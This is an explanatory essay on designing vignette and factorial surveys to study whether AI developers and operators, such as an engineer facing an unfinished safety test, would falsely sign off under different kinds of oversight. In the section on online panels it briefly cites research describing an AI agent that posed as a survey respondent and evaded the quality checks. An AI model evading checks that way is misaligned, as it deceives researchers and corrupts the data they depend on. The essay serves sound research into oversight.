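# Scenario and vignette methods for asking how AI developers and operators would act under oversight

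## What these studies try to find out

Scenario and vignette methods are survey techniques for studying how people would act in situations that researchers cannot easily observe. The researcher writes a short description of an invented situation, called a scenario or vignette, and asks respondents what they would do. Social scientists have used these methods for decades to study subjects such as hiring, migration and bribery. They can also help with the newer question of how the people who build, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave under different kinds of oversight.

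Suppose an engineer at an AI company has to sign a form stating that a safety test is complete, but the test is unfinished and the release is due tomorrow. Would the engineer sign if nobody would ever check? What if a colleague might look at the results, or an outside auditor would? Release decisions depend on such tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle in which developers test a system, fix what they find and test again before deciding whether to release it. A false signature breaks that cycle, and the people deciding on the release may never find out.

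People inside the companies disagree about how much care goes into the work. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. These statements don't show what an individual engineer does when a test is running late.

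### Why the conduct is hard to watch

It is hard to study how AI developers and operators act under oversight by observing them directly, partly because the relevant events are rare. Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. If a third of those launches had involved an unfinished test (an invented figure), an observer would have had four cases to study, far too few to tell whether an auditor made any difference.

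The records are also confidential, because companies test their models in private, and outside auditors depend on data and computing power that private companies control (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). A researcher who asks employees for internal test logs may be asking them to risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on October 1, 2026, after an investigation into suspected leaks to an outside researcher. The three deny breaking any rules (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, while the three warned that their firing could discourage staff from speaking openly (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

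People may also behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which PsyPost's *what is external validity in psychology* calls the Hawthorne effect. This is a nuisance in most research, but it nearly rules out direct observation here, because one of the conditions of interest is the absence of any observer, and a researcher who watches an unchecked engineer removes that condition.

### Developers, operators and oversight conditions

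A *developer* is a person who builds, trains, tests or releases an AI system. This includes safety staff, such as the engineer with the unfinished test. An *operator* is a person who runs an AI system, or approves and supervises its actions, in daily work. For example, a bank employee who accepts or rejects refunds proposed by an AI agent is an operator. A programmer who supervises coding agents while building the next model is both. Outside evaluators also test systems, but for the engineer they are part of the oversight.

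An *oversight condition* has four parts: who can check a person's conduct, how likely a check is, what it can detect and what follows from it. Public debate tends to concentrate on who does the checking. On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House with four layers of checks. Under it, each company should have

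- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment,
- an internal team that determines whether those controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them, and
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports.

The accord leaves most of the rest of the oversight condition unspecified. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it does not identify the auditors, set detailed standards for what they must test, or impose penalties. Even an engineer who knew the full text could not work out how likely anyone was to open the file on a particular test.

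Even "an outside auditor" can mean different things. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has described as a possible conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor on the company's payroll who reads a summary is a weaker check than a state inspector who reads the raw results and can stop the release. Hatheway would hardly call a review meaningful oversight if it could have no consequences. If a scenario mentions an auditor without these details, each respondent may imagine a different one.

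### Three ways of asking

The easiest way to study the engineer's choice is to put the scenario to *stand-ins*, people who do not hold the role, such as students or members of an online panel. Many are available, but most have never worked to a release deadline. A researcher can instead put the same scenario to engineers who sign such forms as part of their job. These engineers know what a late test looks like and what their managers tend to forgive, but there are far fewer of them and they have more reason to be careful about what they write down. The remaining option is to ask engineers about their own work instead of an invented situation, for example whether they have ever signed off an incomplete test or what they expect to do at the next launch. This is *direct elicitation*, and it can be done by survey or interview.

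The use of stand-ins has a precedent in psychology. Clinical psychologists cannot make people ill to study an illness, so they sometimes produce something that resembles it in the laboratory and experiment on that. Macmillan's *Alternative Experimental Designs*, a textbook chapter, calls this an analogue experiment and gives Martin Seligman's work on depression as an example. Seligman exposed animals and people to shocks, loud noises or failed tasks they could not control. The subjects seemed to give up and lose initiative, which suggested to some clinicians that a loss of control might cause depression in ordinary life. According to the chapter, the major limitation of all analogue research is that researchers can never be certain the laboratory phenomenon is the same as the real one.

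In research on oversight, an *analogue study* is a study that uses a simplified stand-in for the real situation, the real people or both. Asking students to imagine being engineers replaces both, while giving engineers an invented scenario replaces only the situation, which leaves one fewer substitution that could distort the results.

Sociology contributed the *factorial survey*, in which researchers randomly vary several features of the description to estimate the effect of each. An encyclopedia entry, *Factorial survey*, traces the idea to Paul Lazarsfeld's comments on his student Peter Rossi's dissertation, about showing respondents descriptions of fictitious families with varying characteristics. Rossi introduced the method in 1979. *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) connects it with an older movement for "indirect measurement", which aimed to bring social context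 into survey questions, and dates that movement to a 1950 article by Donald Campbell.

Suppose the scenario about the unfinished test has three versions of the oversight (nobody checks, a colleague might, an auditor will), two release dates (tomorrow or next month) and two kinds of test (for hacking ability or for biological hazards). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 descriptions, and a computer gives each respondent one or more of them at random. The computer chooses each feature separately, so the people who read about an auditor see, on average, the same mix of dates and tests as the people who read that nobody checks. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the oversight in the description caused the difference.

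### Should, would and did

Researchers can use a factorial survey to ask about a norm ("Should the engineer sign?"), about what respondents predict they would do ("Would you sign?") or about what they have done ("Have you signed such a form in the past year?"). These questions are easy to confuse, but the same person can truthfully answer "no" to the first, "probably" to the second and "yes" to the third.

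Rossi proposed the factorial survey for studying attitudes and normative judgements. Researchers only later used it to study what people intend to do, as Petzold and Wolbring describe in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior*. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, cite a review of 441 such experiments published between 1982 and 2018, 45 percent of which aimed to approximate actual behaviour. They object that the method was not developed for this. The objection has force, but only evidence can show whether the method can approximate actual behaviour.

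*Stated conduct* is what people say they would do, and it often differs from *actual conduct*, which is what they do when the choice is real to them. People can report their past actual conduct, but these reports depend on their memory and willingness to admit things, and cover only the oversight conditions they have worked under. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require evaluators to be embedded inside the companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. Engineers who have never worked beside an embedded evaluator can't report how they acted under that arrangement, so a regulator who wants to know its likely effect before imposing it has to ask engineers what they would do, or run a trial.

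### Levels and effects

The *level* is the share of people who act in a given way. The *effect* is how much that share changes when the oversight condition changes. A survey can get one of them right and the other wrong. Suppose that engineers' answers to the scenario and their real signatures came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Sign when nobody checks | Sign when an auditor will check | Effect of the auditor |
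|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conduct | 10% | 4% | −6 percentage points |
| Actual conduct | 30% | 24% | −6 percentage points |

The survey's estimates are 20 points too low on both levels but exactly right on the effect. Someone deciding whether an auditor is worth the money could use them, because that decision depends mainly on the effect, but they would badly mislead someone who wants to know how many unfinished tests get through.

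The same drop in percentage points can be a different proportional change. If auditors lower the rate of false sign-offs by six points, that is a 60 percent cut from the 10 percent found in stated answers, but only a 20 percent cut from the 30 percent found in actual signatures. A headline that auditors "reduce false sign-offs by 60 percent" would therefore be true of the answers and wrong about the signatures. Anyone who claims that a survey "gets the effect right" needs to specify whether they mean the difference in points, the proportional change or only the direction.

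A survey can also give plausible levels but fail to show a real effect. Both problems have appeared in studies of other kinds of conduct. Petzold and Wolbring found that levels in the survey and in actual behavior were far apart, but the effects went in the same direction. Forster and Neugebauer measured an effect in real decisions that did not appear in their survey at all.

### Social desirability bias and matched validation

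One reason for such mismatches is *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Few engineers would want to tell a stranger that they sign false statements about safety. Scenarios may reduce the problem, because respondents have to weigh several features at once and the sensitive one stands out less. But Forster and Neugebauer caution that where the norm is strong, respondents tend to pay extra attention to the sensitive feature.

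This bias can distort the difference between conditions as well as the level. If it lowers every condition by the same number of percentage points, as in the table above, the difference stays the same. But suppose that 30 percent of engineers would sign unchecked and 10 percent under an auditor, and that only one in ten of those who would sign admits it. The survey then shows 3 percent and 1 percent. The auditor's measured effect is 2 points instead of 20, small enough for a modest sample to miss, even though the ratio is still three to one.

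A further difficulty with surveys about oversight is that if respondents know the researcher can identify them, the survey measures the effect "when you know a researcher is watching you", as Pickett (2025) put it in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*. Anonymity helps, but Forster and Neugebauer (2025) replied in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that respondents will always know they are taking part in a study. So an engineer who imagines that nobody is checking is still being observed, at least in a small way, while answering.

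Researchers can measure how much all this matters with a *matched validation*, which compares what people say they would do with what people actually do in the same choice, ideally using the same people. Petzold and Wolbring set a strict requirement that the respondents, the setting and the features that vary be as similar as possible in both halves of the study, so that the only difference is whether it records an intention or an act. Otherwise a gap between the halves might come from a different sample or different wording. For the unfinished test, researchers would ask engineers about the scenario and then record what comparable engineers, or the same ones, do with a real form under the same oversight.

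Real forms of this kind are rare, so a researcher could wait a long time for one. For some kinds of work, a *planted-fault test* avoids the wait. The tester slips a known error or danger into someone's work to see whether they catch it. For example, an operator who approves an AI agent's actions might receive a request that would delete customer records, mixed in with the day's genuine requests, with a safeguard to prevent the deletion if the operator approves it. The tester decides when the fault appears, and the operator does not know which request is planted. This method can show whether people notice a danger, but it is less suited to studying the engineer, who already knows that the test is unfinished and has to decide whether to sign.

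## Writing the scenario

A scenario about oversight has to tell respondents who they are, what they could do, who might check on them and why they would be tempted. A bad choice about any of these can spoil the answers, however many people respond. In a factorial survey, the text also has to work in every version the computer can produce, including ones the writer didn't imagine.

### One act and one role

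The safest starting point is a single observable act. If a researcher asks engineers whether they would "cut corners on safety", each engineer decides what counts as cutting a corner. Signing a form is less open to interpretation, because a colleague could watch it happen and a researcher could count the signatures. Companies also have real forms, so a matched validation could compare engineers' answers with what they actually sign.

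Small changes of wording can accidentally change the act a scenario describes. Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007), in *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, gave 78 managers scenarios about a manager called Lee. In one sample text, a supervisor orders Lee to release emissions that break environmental standards. In another, Lee considers whether to order an employee to meet competitors and discuss prices. The researchers used the difference between receiving and giving an order to study obedience, but Lee carries out the act in the first text and delegates it in the second. Any effect of the supervisor's order is therefore mixed with the effect of acting directly rather than delegating.

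The role respondents imagine themselves in can affect their answers as much as the act being judged. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people whether a writer who had used AI needed to disclose it, and randomly assigned them to imagine being either the reader or the writer. In the baseline case of their statistical model, the odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80 percent lower among the "writers". When the writer had steered the AI closely, readers thought disclosure less necessary, while writers thought it slightly more necessary. Answers to an oversight scenario could differ in a similar way if half the respondents picture themselves as the engineer and half as a manager judging the engineer.

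The role also includes a level of experience. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, cast their respondents as new employees of a consulting firm choosing between asking a senior analyst and using an AI tool. They chose newcomers because other people's behaviour influences us most when we are unsure what to do. That makes an effect easier to find, but the effect may not carry over to staff who know the workplace. An engineer with three years in the job is a reasonable compromise, since they know the rules but can't overrule a manager.

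### Splitting oversight into parts

Suppose one version of the text has a colleague who might look at the form and another has an outside auditor who certainly will. If fewer people sign in the second version, the researcher can't tell whether they respected the auditor or feared the certainty. To find out, the writer has to split the oversight condition into parts and vary them separately:

| Part of the oversight | Weaker version | Stronger version |
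|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A colleague from another team | An outside auditor |
| How often | One form in twenty | One form in two |
| With what notice | A week's warning | No warning |
| What the check can detect | A missing signature | A mismatch between form and test logs |
| What follows | No action | Removal from release work |

Numbers are better than words for the second row, because "often" means different things to different people. The parts also affect each other. For example, an engineer who gets a week's warning can run the two missing tests before the auditor arrives, so advance notice changes what the check can detect.

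Likelihood and consequence may interact as well. Smith and colleagues asked the managers in their study to rate both the chance and the severity of most punishments on scales from 0 to 10, and multiplied the two ratings to measure the threat. This treats a likely but mild penalty (8 × 2) as equal to an unlikely but harsh one (2 × 8). People may weigh threats this way, and a factorial survey that varies both likelihood and severity can test whether they do.

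### Adding the pressure to sign

If the scenario describes only the oversight, the engineer loses nothing by refusing to sign, so almost every respondent will refuse and the auditor will have almost no one to deter. Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) ran into this problem in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, when they asked business managers and environmental decision-makers about two offences. For discharging toxins into a waterway, 82 percent of the answers were "no chance at all". For ignoring an environmental agency's order, 58 percent were. Differences in oversight could lower only the remaining 18 and 42 percent of answers, so the milder offence left much more room for an effect.

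The writer should therefore choose an act that otherwise decent people sometimes commit, and give them a reason to commit it. In the corporate-crime scenarios, Lee could gain a promotion or a bonus or save the company money, and some versions mentioned that the practice was common in the firm. For the engineer, the natural pressures are the deadline, an instruction from the manager and the habits of colleagues. Varying one of them and holding the others fixed is enough. The manager's instruction is a good candidate, because a regulator would want to know whether an auditor still makes a difference when the manager has told the engineer to commit the act.

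### The engineer's form in full

With these choices made, the text could read as follows, with the variable parts in brackets:

> You are an engineer at a company that develops AI systems, and you have run its safety tests for three years. The company requires ten tests before it releases a model. The new model has passed the eight you have run, and the other two would take three days. The release is tomorrow, and it cannot go ahead until you sign a form stating that all ten tests are complete. [A colleague from another team / The company's internal audit team / An outside auditor] compares [one in twenty / one in two] of these forms with the test logs, without warning and after the release. Last year this check exposed an engineer who had signed for tests that nobody had run, and the company [took no action / took the engineer off release work]. Your manager [leaves the decision to you /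 asks you to sign today]. How likely would you be to sign the form today?

There are three possible checkers, two frequencies, two consequences and two kinds of manager, which makes 24 versions. The notice, the power of the check and the deadline stay the same in every version.

None of these 24 versions describes an engineer whom nobody checks. That condition needs its own text, in which "Nobody compares these forms with the test logs" replaces both the sentence about the checker and the one about last year's engineer. If the writer instead added "nobody" as a fourth checker, the computer would produce sentences such as "Nobody compares one in two of these forms with the test logs". Only the manager still varies in the unchecked condition, so it adds two versions, for a total of 26. If the computer drew evenly from all 26, only one respondent in thirteen would read an unchecked version,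 so the researcher should give these two a larger share of respondents.

The number of versions rises quickly with each added feature. If the writer also varied the notice and the habits of colleagues, there would be 96 checked versions and four unchecked ones, and fewer people would see each one. The writer can limit the problem by leaving features out or by using only some of the combinations. Fang and colleagues varied four features of how a writer had used AI, each with two levels. They used 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that they could still estimate the effect of each feature. With such a design, the researcher can no longer separate some of the joint effects of two features. That might be acceptable in a study of disclosure, but it is risky where the main question is a joint effect, such as whether an auditor matters less when the manager wants a signature.

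### How the corporate-crime studies varied oversight

The closest precedents come from criminologists who put scenarios about corporate crime to managers. *Informal Sanction Threats and Corporate Crime* (Elis and Simpson, 1995) used a factorial survey to study informal sanctions, the social consequences when people learn of an offence but the law does not become involved. Paternoster and Simpson (1996) studied price-fixing, bribery, fraud and environmental violations. Simpson and colleagues report that managers in these scenarios were more willing to offend if the act saved the firm a lot of money or gave it an edge over foreign competitors.

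According to Smith and colleagues, Paternoster and Simpson also found that the threat of punishment lowered stated intentions to offend only among respondents whose moral objections to the offences were below the median. If engineers are similar, the average effect of the auditor would combine those who respond to oversight with those who would never sign anyway.

Smith and colleagues gave each manager in their study three scenarios, on price-fixing, bribery and illegal emissions. The scenarios varied whether the company had a hotline, random audits or a code of ethics, and whether it had fired, reprimanded or ignored an earlier offender. But the only varied feature in their statistical model was a supervisor's order, which raised the stated chance of offending. They measured the threat of legal punishment by asking respondents to estimate it. A greater perceived threat did not reduce offending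 directly but seemed to work through respondents' moral judgement of the act and the reactions they expected from other people.

The 2013 study by Simpson and colleagues is the most useful model for research on AI oversight, because it analysed the varied features themselves. One feature was the company's compliance system, which could be

- an ethics code,
- mandatory ethics training,
- an anonymous hotline,
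- random internal audits, or
- monthly reports of its releases to the Environmental Protection Agency.

The scenarios also varied in whether the company had done nothing to an employee who broke the rules, severely reprimanded them or dismissed them. The analysis covered 237 answers from 161 people.

None of these features had a statistically significant effect on what respondents said they would do, once the researchers controlled for the other features. But respondents' own estimates of the consequences were strongly related to their answers. The odds of being willing to offend were 51 percent lower when the expected informal consequences (losing the job, future prospects or the respect of business associates) were one standard deviation higher, and 43 percent lower when expected legal penalties were one standard deviation higher.

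This result does not settle whether audits work. Fewer than 60 of the scenarios mentioned audits, and the estimate is compatible with anything from an 80 percent cut in the odds of offending to more than a doubling. The comparison was with a company that had an ethics code rather than one with no checks, and the scenarios gave no indication of how likely an audit was.

Simpson and colleagues also published correlations that offer a clue. Respondents who read that the company had fired an offender should have expected worse informal consequences, since these included losing the job, but the correlation between reading this and expecting worse consequences was practically zero (0.003). Many respondents may have skimmed the sentence about the firing or relied on what they knew of their own employers.

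The strong results for respondents' own estimates do not settle the matter either, because those estimates were not randomly assigned. A manager who would never dump toxins may also be the kind of person whose colleagues would be appalled by it, and in that case raising the perceived risk would not change anyone's conduct.

### Making the situation realistic

Respondents found about 35 percent of the scenarios in the 2013 study unrealistic, even though environmental scholars, regulators and executives had reviewed the text. Managers from two large steel and paper companies were less likely to find the scenarios realistic than the broader sample of environmental decision-makers (a correlation of −0.37). People who know a workplace well may notice problems that general experts miss. An engineer who signs release forms every month would probably judge the text above more harshly than a student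 would.

Replacing some of the text with documents can make a scenario more realistic. The engineer could see the form itself, with eight boxes ticked and two empty, and a short email from the manager. Documents suit this case because the real decision involves the same papers. Video is harder to control, because the researcher would have to film each version, and unintended variation in the actor's tone or age could influence respondents. Kornowicz and colleagues took the simpler approach of adding comic illustrations to their text. Illustrations carry a similar but smaller risk, because they have to match every version equally well.

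The writer must also choose between "you" and a character such as Lee. A character makes the question less threatening, which may help people admit things. But in the corporate-crime scenarios Lee always commits the offence, and respondents then estimate the chance that they would do the same, so they compare themselves with a wrongdoer rather than make a choice. Kornowicz and colleagues used "you", but their text also told respondents which option they had picked, in order to measure regret afterwards. For a study of conduct, it seems best to use "you" and end the scenario before the decision. None of these studies compared the two forms, so a researcher who is unsure could try both in a pilot.

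A more ambitious step is to anchor the scenario in the respondent's own work. Researchers in Luxembourg tested whether this matters in a study of hiring in 2018 and 2019. They asked recruiters in catering and information technology to rate invented job applicants who varied in gender, migration background and spells of unemployment. One group saw a screenshot of the advertisement for a real vacancy they were responsible for filling, then rated the applicants for that job. The other group rated the same kinds of applicants for a typical job in their field.

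The real vacancies made little difference. Unemployment lowered the ratings in both groups, for example, and none of the main effects differed significantly between them. This is only weak evidence that invented cases are as good as real ones, because the analysis included just 87 recruiters and the researchers could not assign them to the groups at random. They also had no record of actual hiring decisions, so they could not tell which group's answers were more accurate. The response rate was higher in the group with real vacancies, at 22 percent against 13 percent.

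An anchored version for engineers might begin: "Think of the last release you worked on. Suppose two of the required tests had been missing the day before." Respondents could then fill in the details from memory. But each would start from a different company with its own auditors and habits, and the scenario would have to override the oversight they were used to. Engineers may also be more reluctant than recruiters to answer, since they would be describing possible misconduct at their own employer.

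### Faults and how they show

Random assignment can produce implausible combinations. The features that Simpson and colleagues list for their two scenarios allow 2,160 versions, too many to review one by one. In one of their sample texts, a company presents itself as green, has a better record than the law requires, lets ethics guide its promotions and recently reprimanded an employee severely for an environmental violation. Yet a supervisor asks Lee to discharge toxins at levels far above the permitted limit, a common practice in the firm. In the other sample text, Lee believes that ignoring the agency's order may weaken the firm's position, which leaves no obvious reason to ignore it.

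Researchers can detect this fault by asking participants to rate how believable the situation is and comparing the ratings across versions. They can then reword the text or exclude the least believable combinations. But if they never pair the "asks you to sign" manager with an outside auditor, for example, they can't find out how people behave under that combination.

Another fault is a text that *gives away the right answer*, for example by using a word such as "falsify" or including a long paragraph about the dangers of untested models. Smith and colleagues avoided telling their respondents that the acts were illegal. When a text has this fault, nearly everyone usually gives the same virtuous answer in every version, although they may also do so because they really would behave well.

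In the engineer's text, only the checked versions include the sentence about last year's engineer, which hints that signing is misconduct. A difference between checked and unchecked engineers could therefore come partly from that hint. The comparison among the 24 checked versions is cleaner because all of them mention the earlier case.

The opposite problem is that respondents may disagree about what the rules allow. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied 15 fixed scenarios about students' use of AI to the written policies of 20 Australian universities. A second person independently classified 75 of the resulting cases on a scale from clearly permitted to clearly prohibited, with a separate category for cases the documents did not settle. The two classifications agreed only 57 percent of the time. Engineers who know that their own company tolerates late tests may likewise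 see nothing wrong with signing. After the main question, the researcher should ask whether they think signing would break the company's rules, because an honest misunderstanding could otherwise be counted as a willingness to deceive.

Finally, respondents may *miss the oversight feature*. In the study by Kornowicz and colleagues, respondents learned from a few words whether they had observed their superior or their colleagues. The difference had no significant effect on their regret, and the researchers suspect that the two versions seemed too similar. When some respondents miss a feature, its effect looks smaller than it is. If auditors reduce signing by 10 percentage points among people who notice them, and 19 percent of respondents don't notice, the measured effect will be about 8 points.

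### Comprehension checks and pilot interviews

A *comprehension check* is a question that tests whether respondents have understood what they read. Kornowicz and colleagues asked four such questions after the general instructions, and anyone who got the same question wrong three times had to leave the study. After the scenario, with the text no longer on the screen, the remaining respondents had to recall whom they had observed, what those people usually did and which option they themselves had chosen. Of the 316 people who completed the study, 59 (19 percent) got at least one of these recall questions wrong. Fang and colleagues excluded 55 of their 823 recruits for failing attention checks, which mainly catch people who aren't reading at all.

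For the engineer's form, the recall questions would be who checks the forms, how many they check and what happened to last year's engineer. They should come after the question about signing, because asking them earlier would draw attention to the oversight and could change the answer. Researchers should also ask respondents how likely they think it is that someone would discover a false form, because recall questions alone can't show whether respondents believed what they read. If people who read "one in two" give much the same estimate as people who read "one in twenty", they either missed the number or didn't believe it.

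Dropping everyone who fails a check, as both research teams did, can undo the random assignment. Kornowicz et al. removed respondents who failed the recall check and a few who had read too fast, which left 138 in the versions with colleagues and only 107 in those with a superior. If equal numbers had started in each, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. So the superior may have been easier to miss, and the respondents who remained in those versions may have been unusually careful readers. A researcher can guard against this by reporting the result for all respondents first and then for those who passed.

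Checks reveal that people misunderstood the text, but *pilot interviews* are better at revealing why. The researcher sits down with a few engineers before the survey starts, asks them to think aloud as they read and then has them retell the situation in their own words. Useful questions include:

- Whom do you picture when you read "an outside auditor"?
- What would happen if you refused to sign?
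- What else would you want to know before deciding?
- What do you think this study is trying to find out?

The answers often concern details an outsider would not think of. An engineer might point out that a release with missing tests would normally go to a committee, or that people would sign and add a note about the two tests. The writer would then have to rule out these actions in the text or include them as response options. The last question tests whether the scenario reveals what the researcher hopes to see.

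Smith and colleagues tried an earlier questionnaire on graduate students, revised it, and gave it to business students and a small group of managers. They then held a focus group with some of those respondents and removed the elements people had found unrealistic. The Luxembourg researchers included a similar question in the survey itself, letting recruiters name any selection criteria missing from the descriptions.

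Each interview should use a different version of the scenario, since a sentence that suits one manager may sound absurd with another. With 26 versions, the writer can read every one aloud before the survey starts.

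## Choosing who answers, and how many

Once the text works in every version, the researcher has to find people to read it. Most safety staff at AI companies will ignore the invitation, so the researcher has to consider other respondents too. The table lists them from the closest to the job to the furthest from it:

| Respondents | What the researcher gains | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
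| Safety staff at AI companies | Knowledge of real tests, deadlines and managers | Numbers, and candour if staff fear their employer |
| Other software developers | Experience of deadlines and sign-offs, in larger numbers | Knowledge of safety tests and of how AI companies work |
| Computer science students | Technical knowledge at low cost | Experience of having a job to lose |
| Members of an online panel | Hundreds of answers within days | Most knowledge of the work, and some certainty about who is answering |
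| Language models prompted to play staff | Unlimited answers at almost no cost | Any people at all |

The order depends on the role. If the scenario concerns an operator who approves refunds proposed by an AI agent, a general online panel may be a good source of professionals, because some of its members process refunds for a living.

### Developers inside and outside AI companies

A company can survey its own staff far more easily than an outsider can. *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific* (2022) points out that some researchers at large software firms have had direct access to more than 3,500 developers. But all of those developers had the same employer, which is a particular problem in a study of oversight because everyone in the sample works under the same auditors and knows that the company is asking. Outsiders can write to mailing lists or post on social media, but most of the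 people who answer already care about the subject.

Researchers have traditionally used students as a convenient substitute for professionals, and security researchers have found them acceptable in some coding studies, where skill matters most. Students may be less suitable for the engineer's scenario, which takes almost no skill because anyone can see that eight tests are fewer than ten. The answers depend on how people weigh making a false statement against annoying a manager, and many students have never had a manager whose opinion affected their career.

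Employed developers outside the AI companies are probably the best stand-ins for safety staff. *Where to Recruit for Security Development Studies* (Kaur, Amft and colleagues, 2022) compared 706 participants from six recruitment platforms, and every group reported plenty of experience with software and security. But these skills were self-reported. *Do you really code?* (2021) develops and evaluates screening questions to check whether people who say they can program really can. Such questions give less protection now that a respondent can paste them into a language model.

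### Who is really answering on a panel

De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, re-examined four surveys they had run on the recruitment platform Prolific. They had used attention checks and questions about programming, but many of the written answers still looked AI-generated. Two researchers read all the written answers and marked 9 of 128 from professional developers (7 percent) as suspicious, compared with between 20 and 31 percent in the three surveys about education.

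Suspicion that an answer was AI-written does not prove that it was. An automated detector rated nine of the professionals' answers as certainly AI-written, although the researchers had judged them genuine. Removing the suspicious respondents made little difference to most multiple-choice results. The share of professionals comfortable using generated code without human oversight fell from 24.2 to 23.5 percent, for example, although a few results in the education surveys moved by about six points. This is fairly reassuring for scenario studies, which mostly collect ratings. But a survey with only ratings gives researchers no text to check for AI use, so it is worth adding one open question, such as why the respondent would or would not sign.

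A more alarming possibility is that the respondent isn't a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described an AI agent that gave coherent survey answers and evaded the quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a managed panel, where the platform tracks each account's history and devices. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Their objection doesn't cover people with genuine accounts who let a model write their answers, or people who lie about who they are, which is an older problem. The researcher Leib Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money,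 according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

### Whether stand-ins respond as professionals do

Political science has a large body of evidence on whether professionals respond differently from other people. Joshua Kertzer gathered 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary citizens or a convenience sample. Of the 162 pairs of effects he compared, only 19 (12 percent) differed significantly after he corrected for the number of comparisons. This suggests that researchers who can't recruit professionals may often get similar results from other participants.

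*Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz 2022) found that most of the experiments in Kertzer's study had no measurable effect on either group. This is a weakness because two groups that don't react will look alike even if they differ. Where the public reacted significantly, its reaction differed from that of the elites in 12 of 28 cases (43 percent). Where the elites did, the two groups differed in 19 of 30 cases (63 percent). These figures are also biased, because selecting cases where one group showed a large effect also selects cases where chance exaggerated it, so neither 12 nor 63 percent is a reliable estimate of how often the groups differ.

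Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of people who received no experimental treatment, and found a correlation of 0.87 between elites and the public. Stand-ins may therefore be quite good at showing which options are popular, but less good at showing how much a change in the situation affects people's answers. The correlation can be high even when the estimated support for every option is off by the same 20 points.

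*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is closer to the engineer's case. The researchers gave 11 ethical vignettes to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing. The instruction had no observed effect, so the study has the same weakness as most of the experiments Kertzer gathered.

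A researcher could make this comparison directly for the auditor, but would need more staff than are likely to answer. Suppose that 102 safety staff and 300 other developers each read one version, and that the auditor cuts signing from 50 to 35 percent in both groups. The margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about 22 points in either direction, so the study could not rule out that the auditor had no effect on staff and a large one on other developers. Finding no significant difference between the groups would therefore be almost no evidence that the auditor affects both equally. Giving both groups the same versions and reporting their results separately is still worthwhile, because the study could detect a very large difference.

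### Language models playing staff

A language model can answer the engineer's scenario ten thousand times in an afternoon. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested whether models can replace human participants by repeating 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management journals. They gave the original materials to three models and collected one answer for every original participant. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the significant main effects (those of a single feature), but only 46 to 63 percent of the significant interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In the engineer's scenario, an interaction would be an auditor mattering less when the manager wants a signature.

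The effects were also two to three times too large. The models produced a significant effect in 68 to 83 percent of the cases where the original study had found none. Cui and colleagues point out that some of these effects might be real, and that the human studies might have been too noisy to detect them. But a researcher who uses a model to test whether auditors deter false signatures should expect a positive result even if auditors have no effect. The models also did worse on socially sensitive topics, including ethics.

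Later studies found similar problems. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, reran a survey experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. The models often got the direction of an effect right, but its size and its dependence on other factors varied from model to model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two about equally. Models might also miss the difference between "one in twenty" and "one in two" in the engineer's scenario, where the change in wording is just as small.

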